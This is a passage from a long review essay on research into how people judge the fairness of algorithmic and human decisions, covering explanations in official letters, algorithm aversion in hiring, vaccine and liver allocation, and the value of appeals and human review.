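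Case-based explanations may have done badly because they made it obvious that the system judged people partly by what other people had done. In one, a driver called Sarah learned that she did not qualify for the cheapest insurance because a similar customer, Claire, had later had an accident. All the systems in these stories judged people this way, but the other styles made it less obvious. If this is why case-based explanations did badly, a company could improve its ratings by choosing a style that hides how its system works.

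### Reasons in official letters

Henning and Langenbach did compare giving an explanation with giving none, and on a much larger scale. For *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024), they asked 4,250 people, chosen to resemble the German population in age, gender and education, to rate three decisions by public authorities. The decisions concerned an asylum seeker's request to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother's request for a place for her daughter at a bilingual daycare centre within walking distance, and a graduate's application for a master's course in psychology.

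The researchers varied the reasons given for each decision. In the daycare case, some participants read only that the city could not offer a place. Others also read that the city allocates places under "the applicable regulations", which contained no information about the mother's case. A third version listed the general criteria, such as the capacity of the chosen centres and care close to home. Two further versions added an explanation specific to the mother's application. In one, she read that the centres she had named were full (a causal explanation), and in the other, that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away (a counterfactual explanation). Half the participants saw letters signed by a person, and the other half saw letters that described the decision as fully automated.

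The table shows how much each kind of reason raised fairness ratings, compared with a letter that gave no reasons. Ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7, and the figures combine all three decisions.

| Reason given | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Criteria and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
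| Criteria and the cause of the result | 0.82 | 1.22 |

When decisions came without reasons, participants rated automated ones nearly 0.6 points less fair than human ones. Reasons about the individual case raised the ratings of automated decisions more, which narrowed the gap to about 0.2 points overall and nearly closed it in the university case. German administrative law, like that of some other countries, allows exceptions to the duty to give reasons when a decision is automated. If these results hold outside the experiment, such exceptions let authorities omit reasons where giving them would most improve perceived fairness.

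Averaging obscures some differences between the three decisions. In the daycare case, participants preferred the causal explanation to the counterfactual one by about 0.4 points. Perhaps they thought it unhelpful to tell a mother who wants a nursery within walking distance that she should have applied to one further away. That would fit the complaint about unrealistic alternatives in the earlier interviews. In the university case, the general criteria helped less than the sentence about applicable regulations, at least when a person had made the decision. These criteria were much longer than those in the other two cases, and Henning and Langenbach suggest that too much information may have put people off.

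Participants were also rating a stranger's letter. They hardly distinguished between the fairness of the decision and the fairness of the applicant's treatment (the two ratings correlated at 0.88), so the experiment cannot show whether reasons improved people's view of the procedure in particular.

### Feeling informed and respected

People who believe a decision is really about them may react differently. Ochmann, Michels and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived algorithmic fairness*, created this belief by inventing a market research company and inviting 801 people who take paid surveys online to apply for its well-paid pool of regular participants. Some applicants read that a human resources employee would assess them, and others that an algorithm would. Some of those assessed by the algorithm also read a short account of how it worked. They were told that it would review their demographic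 details and mindset and use data on earlier successful applicants. Others dealt with an algorithm called Emily, which had a woman's face and sent chatty messages with emojis and typing errors. In each of these four conditions, the researchers accepted some applicants and rejected others, making eight groups.

The researchers had expected that explaining how the algorithm worked would improve people's views of the procedure and the result, as well as of the information they received. Instead, the explanation and the human touches mainly affected informational justice (the quality of the explanation) and interpersonal justice (the respect shown). Applicants' views of the selection itself seem to have changed less. One possible reason is that the explanation told them the algorithm would look at their demographic details, which gave them something to object to.

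A study of court decisions also suggests that respect matters. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced the results in November 2026 in a press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. They asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case in which the court had used AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read neither.

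On seven-point scales, explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with an explanation of the system and to 4.33 with an explanation of the result. The researchers attribute 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanation and trust to a feeling of being respected, which fits Lind and Tyler's group-value account. But someone who already trusts a court will probably also call it respectful, so the percentages are weak evidence of which feeling came first.

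It is also unclear how far these results apply to people with real cases. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reviewed research on AI in the British justice system and found no study of how AI-assisted processes affected the people whose cases went through them.

### Why the findings conflict

Differences in what each study disclosed explain some of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues cite a 2016 study by René Kizilcec in which students graded each other's work and an algorithm corrected the grades. Students trusted the system more when they learned how it made the corrections. When they also saw the original grades and the adjustments, those who had received less than they expected trusted it less. The details of a result can make people feel cheated by showing them exactly what they lost, which a general account of the rule is unlikely to do.

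The results also depend on what was compared. Henning and Langenbach compared giving reasons with giving none and found clear benefits, as did the court researchers. The experiment with 325 people compared one style of explanation with another and found little difference. Both findings can be right, because giving reasons may help even if the style of explanation matters little.

Researchers also measure different attitudes, and explanations don't affect them all equally. Understanding a decision is only loosely related to thinking the process fair. The two correlated at 0.40 in the experiment on styles. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), a pilot study, found a correlation of 0.23, which was not statistically significant. Understanding correlated much more strongly with informational justice, as one would expect, since a person who understands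 an explanation will usually think it a good one. A study that measures whether people feel well informed is therefore more likely to find that explanations help than one that measures whether people think the procedure was fair.

The pilot study also found that participants who knew more about AI rated the procedure, the explanations and the decision-maker more favourably. An explanation that works on computer science students may therefore work less well on the general public.

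In an experiment on resource allocation with 929 people, Pfeuffer found that whether people got the result they wanted predicted perceived fairness better than any other single factor, including transparency.

### Informing or reassuring

The sentence about applicable regulations in the German experiment was a deliberate placebo. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues used the word "placebic" for information that has the form of a reason but no content, and in 2019 Eiband and colleagues studied how placebic explanations affect trust in intelligent systems. Such explanations serve as a control, as placebos do in drug trials. If people react as well to an empty explanation as to a real one, they are responding to being given an explanation rather than to what it tells them.

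By this test, much of the benefit of explaining human decisions came from reassurance. The empty sentence raised fairness ratings by 0.39 points, nearly half the 0.82-point gain from the best explanation. In the university case, reasons about the applicant did no better than the empty sentence when a person had decided. For automated decisions, the empty sentence raised ratings by 0.30 points, only about a quarter of the 1.22-point gain from the best explanation, which suggests that people cared more about the content.

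The sentence may have some content, since it states that the authority followed its rules. But the mother cannot check this without knowing the rules.

An explanation that does better than a placebo doesn't necessarily inform people, because a detailed falsehood might do just as well. In Ochmann and colleagues' study, applicants read how an algorithm would assess them, but the researchers actually decided at random and told everyone so afterwards. Participants in the German experiment likewise could not check whether the daycare centres were really full.

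A stricter test would be to explain sound and faulty decisions in the same way and see whether people can tell them apart. A good explanation should make people think worse of a decision that contains a mistake. Lee and colleagues' table had a similar effect, since it showed participants uneven divisions they had not known about, and some lowered their ratings in response. The researchers worried that designers who learn this will hide information from the people who receive least, although designers might also respond by treating those people better.

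The drop in people's intention to appeal in the court study is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose the city wrongly refuses 10 of its 70 unsuccessful families. With no explanation, 35 of the 70 appeal, including five of the 10. A soothing letter that gives no details might cut appeals to 14, only two of them from wrongly refused families. A letter that sets out each family's recorded details might also cut appeals to 14, but with nine from wrongly refused families. The city would see the same drop either way, but if every justified appeal succeeds, the soothing letter leaves eight mistakes uncorrected and the detailed one leaves one.

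## Algorithms and humans as allocators of scarce goods

In the German experiment on official letters, people rated a refusal without reasons nearly 0.6 points less fair when it came from a computer than when it came from an official. Other researchers have found no such difference, and some have found that people prefer the computer to decide. The cleanest comparison keeps the allocation the same and changes only who people are told made it. In the nursery case, researchers would tell some parents that an algorithm had chosen the 30 families, and others that an official had chosen the same 30.

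Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for a preference for human judgment over a computer's, and "algorithm appreciation" for the opposite. Chugunova and Luhan (2024) point out in *Ruled by robots* that most research on either concerns people who can choose whether to use an algorithm. When a family applies for a nursery place, the city makes that choice for them.

Of the 39 studies in the first version of Starke and colleagues' review (the version published in 2022 covers 58), 14 asked whether people think humans or algorithms decide more fairly. Their results conflict. In one survey, 54 percent of respondents said AI would make fairer decisions and 33 percent said a human would. In another study, people thought algorithms were fairer for university admissions. But people thought humans were fairer in studies of criminal justice, hiring and the division of goods or chores within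 a group. Two other studies found no significant difference.

In one experiment in Germany and the United States, participants rated algorithms higher for consistency and humans higher for personableness. Much of the other evidence fits this pattern. People tend to credit algorithms with impartiality and humans with attention to individual circumstances, so their overall preference depends partly on which of these qualities a study brings to mind.

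Nearly all of this evidence is now dated. The main experiments described below appeared between 2021 and 2024, and some of the others are older. Several of the researchers collected their data before ChatGPT existed, when people asked about "AI" had much weaker systems in mind. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* covers 251 studies up to March 2025, but most are ordinary surveys. It classes only 12.4 percent as survey experiments, which can isolate the effect of who decides.

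### Impartiality

Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked about 120 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies. At one, an experienced manager would decide whom to hire using personal judgment. At the other, an AI program would decide by analysing large amounts of data. Participants used a slider to show which procedure they thought was more impartial, from −10 for the human to +10 for the AI. The average answer was 4.18, yet 76.7 percent wanted the manager to decide about them.

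One reason may be that they did not want to be judged impartially. On average, they thought the manager would give them a better chance of getting the job. One wrote that "the machine doesn't take into account my charm". Similarly, in the creativity contest, arguing their case made people overestimate their chances of winning.

In a second experiment, Claudy and colleagues told 369 people that the human was biased. Each person considered four decisions, about hiring, lay-offs, university admission and a loan, and chose between the biased human and a computer program that ignored characteristics such as age and gender.

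| What people read about the human | Chose the human | Chose the program |
|---|---|---|
| Biased in their favour | 63% | 37% |
| Biased, but they did not know in which direction | 37% | 63% |
| Biased against them | 19% | 81% |

The top and bottom rows mostly show self-interest, although more than a third of people turned down a human who would have favoured them. In the middle row, most people chose the program. This row is more informative because people who don't know which way a bias runs can't choose the human for their own advantage.

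However, the researchers had promised these participants that the program had no preferences about demographic characteristics. Real applicants get no such guarantee, and they seldom know for certain that an official is biased. In a third experiment, which came closer to ordinary life, Claudy and colleagues asked 318 people to imagine that they managed a shop and were applying for a new post. Half read that people in their industry respected them highly, and half that people in their industry looked down on them. Only 19.3 percent of the respected group chose an interview with an AI. The expectation of prejudice roughly doubled that share in the other group, to 41.4 percent, which was still a minority.

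People who expected prejudice also rated impartiality as more important to their choice (4.03 out of 5) than those who expected respect did (3.74). People seem to value an impartial decision-maker more when they expect a biased one to harm them. An American experiment on policing that Starke and colleagues review fits this explanation. Black respondents rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones only when Black people were poorly represented among the humans who would otherwise decide.

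This faith in algorithms can be misplaced. *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference on the legitimacy* (Lünich and Kieslich, 2022) describes how the German state of Bavaria gave out appointments for COVID-19 vaccinations in early 2021. People aged 80 or over were eligible, as were younger people at high risk, such as medical staff. An algorithm gave priority to people with higher scores. The older group's scores were their ages, while each younger person got a random number between 80 and 100. If these were whole numbers, a 30-year-old nurse had 19 chances in 21, or about 90 percent, of outranking an 81-year-old. Few 80-year-olds got appointments, and staff had to contact them manually.

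The algorithm was unfair to 80-year-olds, even though no one at the vaccination centres had favoured a friend and no hostility towards old people was involved. People may overlook this kind of error because they know more about human prejudice than about faulty formulas. They may also forgive it more easily, since one study in the review by Starke and colleagues found that people were more willing to accept a discriminatory result when they thought an algorithm had produced it. An authority could therefore make a biased allocation more acceptable merely by attributing it to a computer.

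### Attention to individual circumstances

According to Starke and colleagues, people who judge humans to be fairer than algorithms do so mainly because they think algorithms ignore context and anything hard to quantify. For example, parents may object if a computer decides whether a grandmother's illness counts as hardship, though few would object to it measuring how far they live from the nursery.

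Several experiments support this distinction. In a 2018 experiment, people thought humans and algorithms were equally fair at tasks that required mechanical skills, but humans were fairer at tasks that required human judgment. In a 2021 experiment, people thought algorithms were fairer for simple decisions because they considered computers more objective. They thought humans were fairer for complex decisions because they expected algorithms to miss particular circumstances.

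Allocating donated livers requires both prediction and value judgment. A computer can predict how long a patient will live with or without a transplant, but someone still has to decide how to weigh longer survival against urgent need. Hospitals already rely on formulas for much of this. In the United Kingdom, the most urgent cases come first, and a score based on 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor ranks everyone else on the waiting list.

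Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023), in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, surveyed 172 British adults about going further and using AI. Most found it acceptable (69.2 percent), though fewer than found AI acceptable in medicine generally (84.3 percent). The respondents also compared AI with human decision-makers on particular traits:

- 89 percent thought AI would be more consistent.
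- 82 percent thought AI would be less biased.
- 73.3 percent thought AI would be less likely to consider the nuances of individual cases.

Most participants (61.6 percent) also agreed that AI would dehumanise healthcare. This belief was the best predictor of how acceptable they found AI in liver allocation. Beliefs about nuance and bias predicted acceptance more weakly. Beliefs about consistency did not predict it significantly, probably in part because almost everyone agreed that AI would be consistent.

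By the respondents' stated priorities, however, AI should do well. When asked to divide 100 points among five qualities of a decision-maker, they gave the most to accuracy, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy. Perhaps people do not need the transplant committee to feel sorry for them, but still dislike patients being treated only as data. Or they may have given the answer that seemed more rational when asked to weigh the qualities against each other.

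The survey did not ask respondents to choose between AI and a transplant committee, so the 69.2 percent does not show that people preferred AI. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues left out the comparison on purpose, because earlier research had found that people tend to prefer humans for medical and ethical decisions when everything else is equal. They accept that this may have produced more favourable answers. In the same survey, 10.5 percent of respondents said they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI allocated livers. If even some of them followed through, a more accurate system might have fewer livers to allocate.

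The belief that algorithms overlook individuals seems open to change. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues cite a study in which patients became less averse to medical AI after learning how it took their individual characteristics into account. In the experiment on German letters, reasons specific to the applicant's case narrowed the gap between human and automated decisions, perhaps because they showed that the computer had considered the case at all.

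*Artificial fairness?*, a study of policing, complicates this account. In it, 642 people read about a police decision that was made by a human or an algorithm, concerned an individual or an area, and had a successful or an unsuccessful outcome. Overall, people trusted the human's decisions more, but almost all of this gap came from decisions about areas. On a standardised scale, the average gap was 0.60 points for areas and only 0.02 for individuals. If people prefer humans mainly because humans attend to individuals, the gap should have been larger for decisions about individuals. Perhaps participants thought that judging an area requires local knowledge that a computer lacks.

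People also have reasons that fit neither trait. *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* analysed 3,697 written answers explaining why various uses of automated decision-making seemed fair or unfair. It sorted the reasons into 23 types under four themes: human elements in decision-making, shortcomings of the data, the social impact of AI and the properties of AI itself. A parent might, for example, object to the nursery algorithm because the city's records are out of date, and would have the same objection to an official who used them.

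The complaint about missing context was accurate for most systems that participants in these studies had encountered at the time. A language model can read a parent's paragraph about night shifts, which a fixed formula cannot use. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues, writing after ChatGPT appeared, noted that someone could already ask such a model to choose between transplant patients. Parents might still doubt that a model had weighed their paragraph correctly, and they would have little way to check.

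### Choosing the algorithm and preferring the human

Chugunova and Luhan had an algorithm or a human redistribute real money, whereas people in the studies above only imagined an allocation or gave an opinion about one. The 212 participants, almost all students, took part online through a laboratory in Hamburg. A few served as the human decision-makers. The rest earned tokens from a coin toss, counting zeros in grids of digits, and solving a reasoning puzzle, which represented luck, effort and talent respectively. The researchers then paired the players, showed them both players' earnings, and asked whether a human or the algorithm should redistribute the tokens. If a pair disagreed, chance decided whose choice counted. Each player did this six times with different partners.

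The human was an uninvolved participant who was paid a flat fee and told to "make a fair decision". The algorithm used an earlier survey in which 506 people in Germany and the United Kingdom said how they would divide the tokens in each possible situation. It picked one of their answers at random, so more common answers were more likely to be chosen. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, 76.48 percent of the people surveyed left the tokens where they were and 21.94 percent split them equally, so the algorithm chose these options with the same probabilities.

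Players chose the algorithm 63 to 64 percent of the time. To test whether they did so for fear of bias, the researchers had asked everyone at the start which of two paintings they preferred. Earlier experiments had used this trivial difference to make people favour their own group. In one version, players learned which painting their partner and the potential human decision-maker had chosen, but this made no difference to their choices. They chose the algorithm 64.6 percent of the time when the human had reason to favour the partner and 63.4 percent when the human had reason to favour the player.

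A shared taste in paintings is weaker evidence of bias than being told outright, which may explain why this result differs from that of Claudy and colleagues, whose participants changed their minds when they heard that the human was biased. The human decision-makers in the token experiment also did not favour people who shared their taste. Players did notice the possibility of bias, since those who learned about the paintings rated the eventual decisions about a third of a point less fair, on a seven-point scale, than those who did not.

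If impartiality did not make the algorithm attractive, the way the options were described may have. Players read that the algorithm would follow what several hundred people considered fair, while the alternative was one stranger. They may have preferred a crowd's judgment to an individual's, and might have felt differently about an algorithm written by one programmer. Chugunova and Luhan found that players who disliked risk were no more likely to choose the algorithm, which is some evidence that fear of one person's whims was not the reason. But someone who is happy to take risks may still think that several hundred people know better than one what is fair.

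Players then saw the decisions and rated their fairness and their own satisfaction with them. Chugunova and Luhan found that the same players who had mostly chosen the algorithm rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's on both measures, after allowing for how the tokens were divided. Getting the type of decision-maker they had asked for made no difference to their ratings. The gap is small and not very robust. In an analysis that also compared different players with one another, and included some who had no choice of decision-maker, the difference in fairness ratings fell to about 0.12 points and was not statistically significant.

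Inconsistency mattered much more. Players tolerated decisions based on a principle they did not share, such as splitting everything equally or letting people keep what they had earned by effort. They objected to decisions that followed no principle, such as one that let a player keep tokens from a lucky coin toss but split those earned by counting zeros. Players rated such decisions 1.38 points lower for fairness, whether a human or the algorithm had made them.

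The algorithm made inconsistent decisions 13 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for humans. It copied people's answers through separate random draws for luck, effort and talent, so it could combine one person's view of luck with another's view of effort, even though each person may well have had a coherent view. The extra 10 percentage points of inconsistent decisions would lower its average fairness rating by about 0.10 × 1.38, or 0.14 points. With the quarter-point preference for humans, the total gap is nearly 0.4 points. A better design could remove the 0.14 points, but might not affect the preference for humans.

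This means that even if a city wins a vote to use an algorithm, parents may not like the algorithm's decisions. The players chose the algorithm before they knew what it would do, and parents consulted about a new system wouldn't know either.

### Who receives the good

People sometimes care so much about who gets a good that it hardly matters to them who allocates it. Lünich and Kieslich tested this with 1,602 Germans, sampled using quotas for age, gender and education, between 26 March and 12 April 2021, when the general public could not yet get a COVID-19 vaccine. Each respondent read that either a computer system or Germany's standing commission on vaccination had drawn up a vaccination plan that gave priority to either teachers or prisoners, both groups at high risk of infection.

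Before reading the plan, respondents rated how they would feel about early vaccination for each group, giving teachers an average of 4.31 out of 5 and prisoners 2.09. After reading it, they rated the decision 0.66 points less legitimate if it put prisoners first. They rated a decision to put teachers first at about 3.4 out of 5, whether the commission or the computer had made it.

Contrary to their expectation, Lünich and Kieslich found that people who trusted the computer were no readier to accept its unpopular plan to vaccinate prisoners. Trust in the commission did not help either. People who trusted AI more in general were much more likely to think computers useful for distributing vaccines, but trust in whoever had made a particular plan barely predicted how legitimate people would find it.

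The researchers measured legitimacy by averaging people's agreement with four statements: that they accepted the decision, agreed with it, were satisfied with it and recognised it. Someone could think the commission had every right to put prisoners first, yet score low because they disagreed with the plan. Two of the four statements are closer to outcome favourability than to perceived legitimacy, so the 0.66-point drop partly shows that people disliked a result they had already said they would dislike. It is weaker evidence that they questioned anyone's right to decide. This objection applies less to the finding that the type of decision-maker made no difference, although a scale that measured only the right to decide might have found a difference.

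### What people want an allocator to achieve

In most of these experiments, people had to guess how well each decision-maker would perform, so someone who chose the human may have disliked algorithms on principle or may just have expected them to make more mistakes. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, separated these possibilities by telling people how each decision-maker performed. In their conjoint experiment, 9,030 people chose between pairs of decision-makers for two tasks, releasing defendants before trial and approving bank loans. Each profile showed whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, how many defendants committed crimes or loans defaulted, and the false positive rates for white people and for minorities.

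A false positive in lending is the refusal of someone who would have repaid. An invented example shows what respondents had to weigh:

| | Loans that default | White applicants wrongly refused | Minority applicants wrongly refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker A | 5% | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Decision-maker B | 8% | 15% | 15% | None |

Someone who cares mainly about the bank's losses would choose A, and someone who cares mainly about equal treatment would choose B. Bansak and Paulson call the first concern efficiency and the second fairness. In both the bail and loan scenarios, efficiency had the most influence on people's choices of all the performance measures, and fairness had the least.

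The order of importance was much the same for humans and algorithms. Even so, one group of people preferred human decision-makers in the real world and another preferred algorithms. Bansak and Paulson conclude that people want similar things from either type of decision-maker but have very different beliefs about which will deliver them. On this view, much of the disagreement is about facts, and evidence about error rates could narrow it.

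Respondents gave fairness little weight, but "fairness" here means only that the two groups suffer wrongful refusals at the same rate, which is a matter of distributive justice. The profiles did not mention explanations, appeals or the chance to be heard, so the experiment cannot show how much people would give up for a fairer procedure. Respondents also judged the decision-makers as members of the public, not as defendants or borrowers, and a person who has just been wrongly refused a loan would probably care more about wrongful refusals.

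*Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law journal article on consumers' attitudes, reports that people preferred an algorithm to a human for decisions about themselves in a range of scenarios, and that cost, speed and accuracy strongly influenced their preferences. The article contrasts these preferences with the views of legal scholars, most of whom are sceptical of algorithms.

### Why the results differ

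The main studies asked people in different positions about different goods, and gave them different information.

| Study | Good | Position of the participants | What they knew about the decision-makers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudy and colleagues, first experiment | A job | Imagined applicants | Experienced manager or AI that uses large amounts of data | 77% chose the human |
| Claudy and colleagues, second experiment | Jobs, loans, university places | Imagined applicants | Human with a bias of unknown direction, or unbiased program | 63% chose the program |
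| Chugunova and Luhan | Money they had earned | Directly affected | One stranger, or an algorithm based on several hundred people's views | 63–64% of choices went to the algorithm, but human decisions got slightly better ratings |
| Lünich and Kieslich | Vaccines | Mostly observers | Expert commission or computer system | No difference |
| Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues | Livers | Observers | A general explanation of AI | 69% found AI acceptable, with no human alternative |
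| Bansak and Paulson | Bail, loans | Observers | Stated error rates | Performance mattered, and people disagreed about who performs better |

Higher stakes do not consistently lead people to favour algorithms or humans. One study in the review by Starke and colleagues found that people thought algorithms fairer than humans for high-impact decisions in health and justice, though not overall. Lünich and Kieslich expected a similar advantage for the computer in allocating vaccines but did not find one. The kind of judgment involved seems to predict people's views better than the stakes do. Hiring requires judging whether a candidate will fit in, which people think humans do well, whereas people can imagine a computer calculating a patient's risk of dying without a new liver.

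The human alternative also varies between studies. Most applicants who were offered an experienced manager wanted one, but most players who were offered a random stranger did not. Neither result shows what people think of human decision-makers in general. A nursery's algorithm should be compared with whoever would otherwise handle the applications, who may be a thoughtful specialist or a clerk with four minutes for each one.

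Being affected by a decision does not explain people's preferences either, since job applicants preferred the human and token players preferred the algorithm. The applicants may have expected the manager to get to know them, so they could hope to explain a gap in their employment history or make a good impression. In the token experiment, the human saw only the players' earnings and, in one version, their choice of painting. Players could not tell the human anything, so they had no reason to expect a person to consider their circumstances more than a computer would. Researchers could test this explanation by letting some players send the decision-maker a message, as Kleine and colleagues did in their experiment on voice. If it is right, more of those players should choose the human.

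It would also follow that a city gains little by replacing its algorithm with officials who see only the same form, because parents would lose the impartiality they associate with computers without getting the individual attention they associate with people. Officials and algorithms can also work together. In the liver survey, 87.2 percent of respondents thought a transplant committee should be able to overrule the AI.

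An experiment by Ötting and Maier (2018), cited by Claudy and colleagues, varied both whether a workplace decision followed a fair procedure and whether a human, a robot or a computer system made it. Fair procedures improved employees' attitudes and behaviour with all three.

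## Human involvement, appeal and opting out

A city that uses an algorithm can still involve people in the decision. In the nursery case, the algorithm could suggest a score for each family and leave the final decision to an official. The city could instead let the algorithm decide and allow refused families to appeal to an official. Or it could let any family opt out when it applies and be assessed by an official from the start.

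If an official decides every case, all 100 families get human attention without having to ask for it. With an appeal, only refused families who ask for a review get it, so at most 70 do. An opt-out lets a family avoid the algorithm, but the family must choose before knowing whether the algorithm would have given it a place.

### Choosing between hiring systems

Earlier experiments mostly tested such features without varying how often the system made mistakes, or asked people to judge decisions about others. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, avoided both problems with a conjoint experiment on 1,919 Americans looking for work. Three-quarters said AI had evaluated them before. Each person saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the one in each pair they would rather be evaluated by.

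Six features of the systems varied at random. The AI either decided alone, screened applicants before a human chose among those who passed, or made suggestions to a human who decided. The system wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 percent of qualified applicants. The other four features were each either present or absent: a meaningful explanation, a human evaluation from the start (the opt-out), a human review after rejection (the appeal) and an independent audit for bias.

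| Change to the system | Effect on the probability of being chosen |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 0.287 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |
| A human decides after AI screening, instead of AI alone | 0.257 |
| Appeal | 0.156 |
| Opt-out | 0.129 |
| Explanation | 0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | 0.068 |

The figure of 0.156 means that adding an appeal raised a system's chance of being chosen by 15.6 percentage points, averaged over its other features. Systems with an appeal were chosen in 57.9 percent of their comparisons, and systems without one in 42.3 percent. The average doesn't show what share of job seekers care about appeals, because it could come from a mild preference that nearly everyone shares or a strong preference that a minority holds.

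Putting a human in charge had almost exactly the same effect as cutting wrongful rejections by 20 percentage points. Among 1,000 qualified applicants, that cut would prevent 200 wrongful rejections. But the experiment does not show that any particular applicant would accept more wrongful rejections to have a human decide, and respondents might have chosen differently if they had read about 200 people instead of a percentage.

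The bias audit had the smallest effect, as the researchers had predicted. An audit tests for unequal treatment across groups, but a rejected applicant can't use it to get her own application reconsidered.

Wang and colleagues measured perceived legitimacy separately by asking whether an employer that uses AI in hiring has the right to decide this way. The average answer was 2.85 out of 5, while the average intention to apply to such employers was 3.24. About 8 percent of respondents doubted the employer's right but intended to apply anyway. An employer that interprets many applications as approval may therefore be mistaken, since people who need work can't always be selective about where they apply.

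### Do people value appeals only because they correct mistakes?

The experiment was designed mainly to find out why people value these features. If job seekers want an appeal only because it can reverse a wrongful rejection, they should want it more when wrongful rejections are common. But they might want it just as much when such rejections are rare if part of its value is that it treats them as people who deserve a hearing, as the group-value account suggests.

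The published estimates give a rough idea of how large the difference should be. Each percentage point of wrongful rejections lowered a system's chance of being chosen by about 0.014. Suppose people believe that appeals reverse half of all wrongful rejections. In a system that wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants, appeals would then spare 5 percent of qualified applicants and should raise the system's chance of being chosen by about 5 × 0.014, or 0.07. In a system that wrongly rejects 30 percent, appeals would spare 15 percent and should raise that chance by about 0.21, which is 0.14 more.

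It actually rose by 0.001. At a 10 percent error rate, an appeal was already worth 0.150, slightly more than the 0.14 that the same calculation gives for removing every error. (This assumes that people value each point between 10 percent and zero as much as they value each point between 30 and 10, which the experiment did not test.)

A small or noisy experiment can miss a real rise, so Wang and colleagues announced before examining the data that they would treat any change smaller than 0.05 in either direction as negligible. They would conclude that a feature's value held steady only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval lay within this equivalence bound.

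| Feature | Change in its effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval | Within ±0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.001 | −0.020 to 0.022 | Yes |
| Opt-out | +0.005 | −0.016 to 0.026 | Yes |
| Explanation | +0.010 | −0.011 to 0.030 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +0.012 | −0.009 to 0.032 | Yes |
| Human involvement | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 | No |

The 0.05 bound is a judgment, and a fairly generous one. A change of that size would be nearly a third of the total effect of an appeal and almost three-quarters of the effect of an audit. The result for appeals is still convincing because appeals and opt-outs also pass a stricter test with a bound of 0.03. The result for audits is weaker because the data are compatible with an increase of nearly half the audit's average effect.

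Human involvement failed the test because its value may have fallen by more than 0.05, whereas the error-correction account predicts a rise. Its value was 0.285 at a 10 percent error rate, 0.289 at 20 percent and 0.239 at 30 percent, so it fell only between 20 and 30 percent. The fall was not statistically significant in a second model, which measured effects in odds instead of percentage points. The researchers conclude only that they can't show the value of human involvement to be constant, not that people care less about it when a system is poor.

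### Other reasons for a constant value

The results are evidence against the simplest version of the error-correction account, but they do not show that people value appeals as a sign of respect. Wang and colleagues point out that applicants may trust an appeal less when a system makes more mistakes. If people expected appeals to succeed for all of the 10 percent wrongly rejected by a good system but only a third of the 30 percent wrongly rejected by a bad one, they would value an appeal equally in both, even if they cared only about mistakes. Applicants may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate implied.

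Someone who hopes to persuade a reviewer also has a self-interested reason to want an appeal, however accurate the system is. An appeal gives a second chance to everyone the system rejects, including those it rejected correctly. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) proposed that people prefer human reviewers because they expect to influence them more easily. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants valued contact with a reviewer partly because it would let them influence the decision and partly because it would ensure understanding. The job applicants in Claudy and colleagues' study who expected a manager to give them a better chance than an AI would had a similar motive.

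The constant values may also reflect how people answer this kind of survey. Judging by the pay, the whole questionnaire probably took about five minutes. Someone comparing two columns in a hurry might add up each system's advantages without considering how they work together, and so value an appeal equally whatever the error rate. Consistent with this, respondents valued an opt-out equally whether the AI decided alone or a human already decided, though it should be more useful in the first case. But they did not simply count features, since they gave an appeal more than twice the weight of an audit.

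A better test would be to tell people what share of mistaken refusals an appeal reverses, and to vary that share. If varying the share made little difference, the case for a motive other than correcting mistakes would be much stronger.

### How much of the decision the human makes

"Human involvement" can mean anything from reading every application to glancing at a few difficult ones. In the hiring experiment, the benefit was 0.287 when a human decided after AI suggestions and 0.257 when a human decided only among applicants the AI had let through. The second arrangement got about 90 percent of the benefit of the first, even though no human reads the applications the AI rejects, so the AI alone decides the outcome for those applicants.

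The gap between the two arrangements did not grow with the AI's error rate, although it should have if people wanted a human mainly to catch the AI's mistakes. Either respondents were content to have a person somewhere in the process, or they did not notice what screening would mean for the people it rejected. Employers could therefore make their system look better by adding a human at the last stage, while the machine still does most of the rejecting.

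*Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) compared degrees of human involvement in predictive policing, school admissions and the relocation of refugees. Its scenarios ranged from full human discretion, through machine predictions with high or low human involvement, to fully automated decisions. People rated machine predictions with high human involvement as the fairest, ahead of full human discretion, and fully automated decisions as the least fair. Beliefs about accuracy explained part of the difference. People perhaps favored the combination because they expected the machine's consistency and the human's judgment to complement each other.

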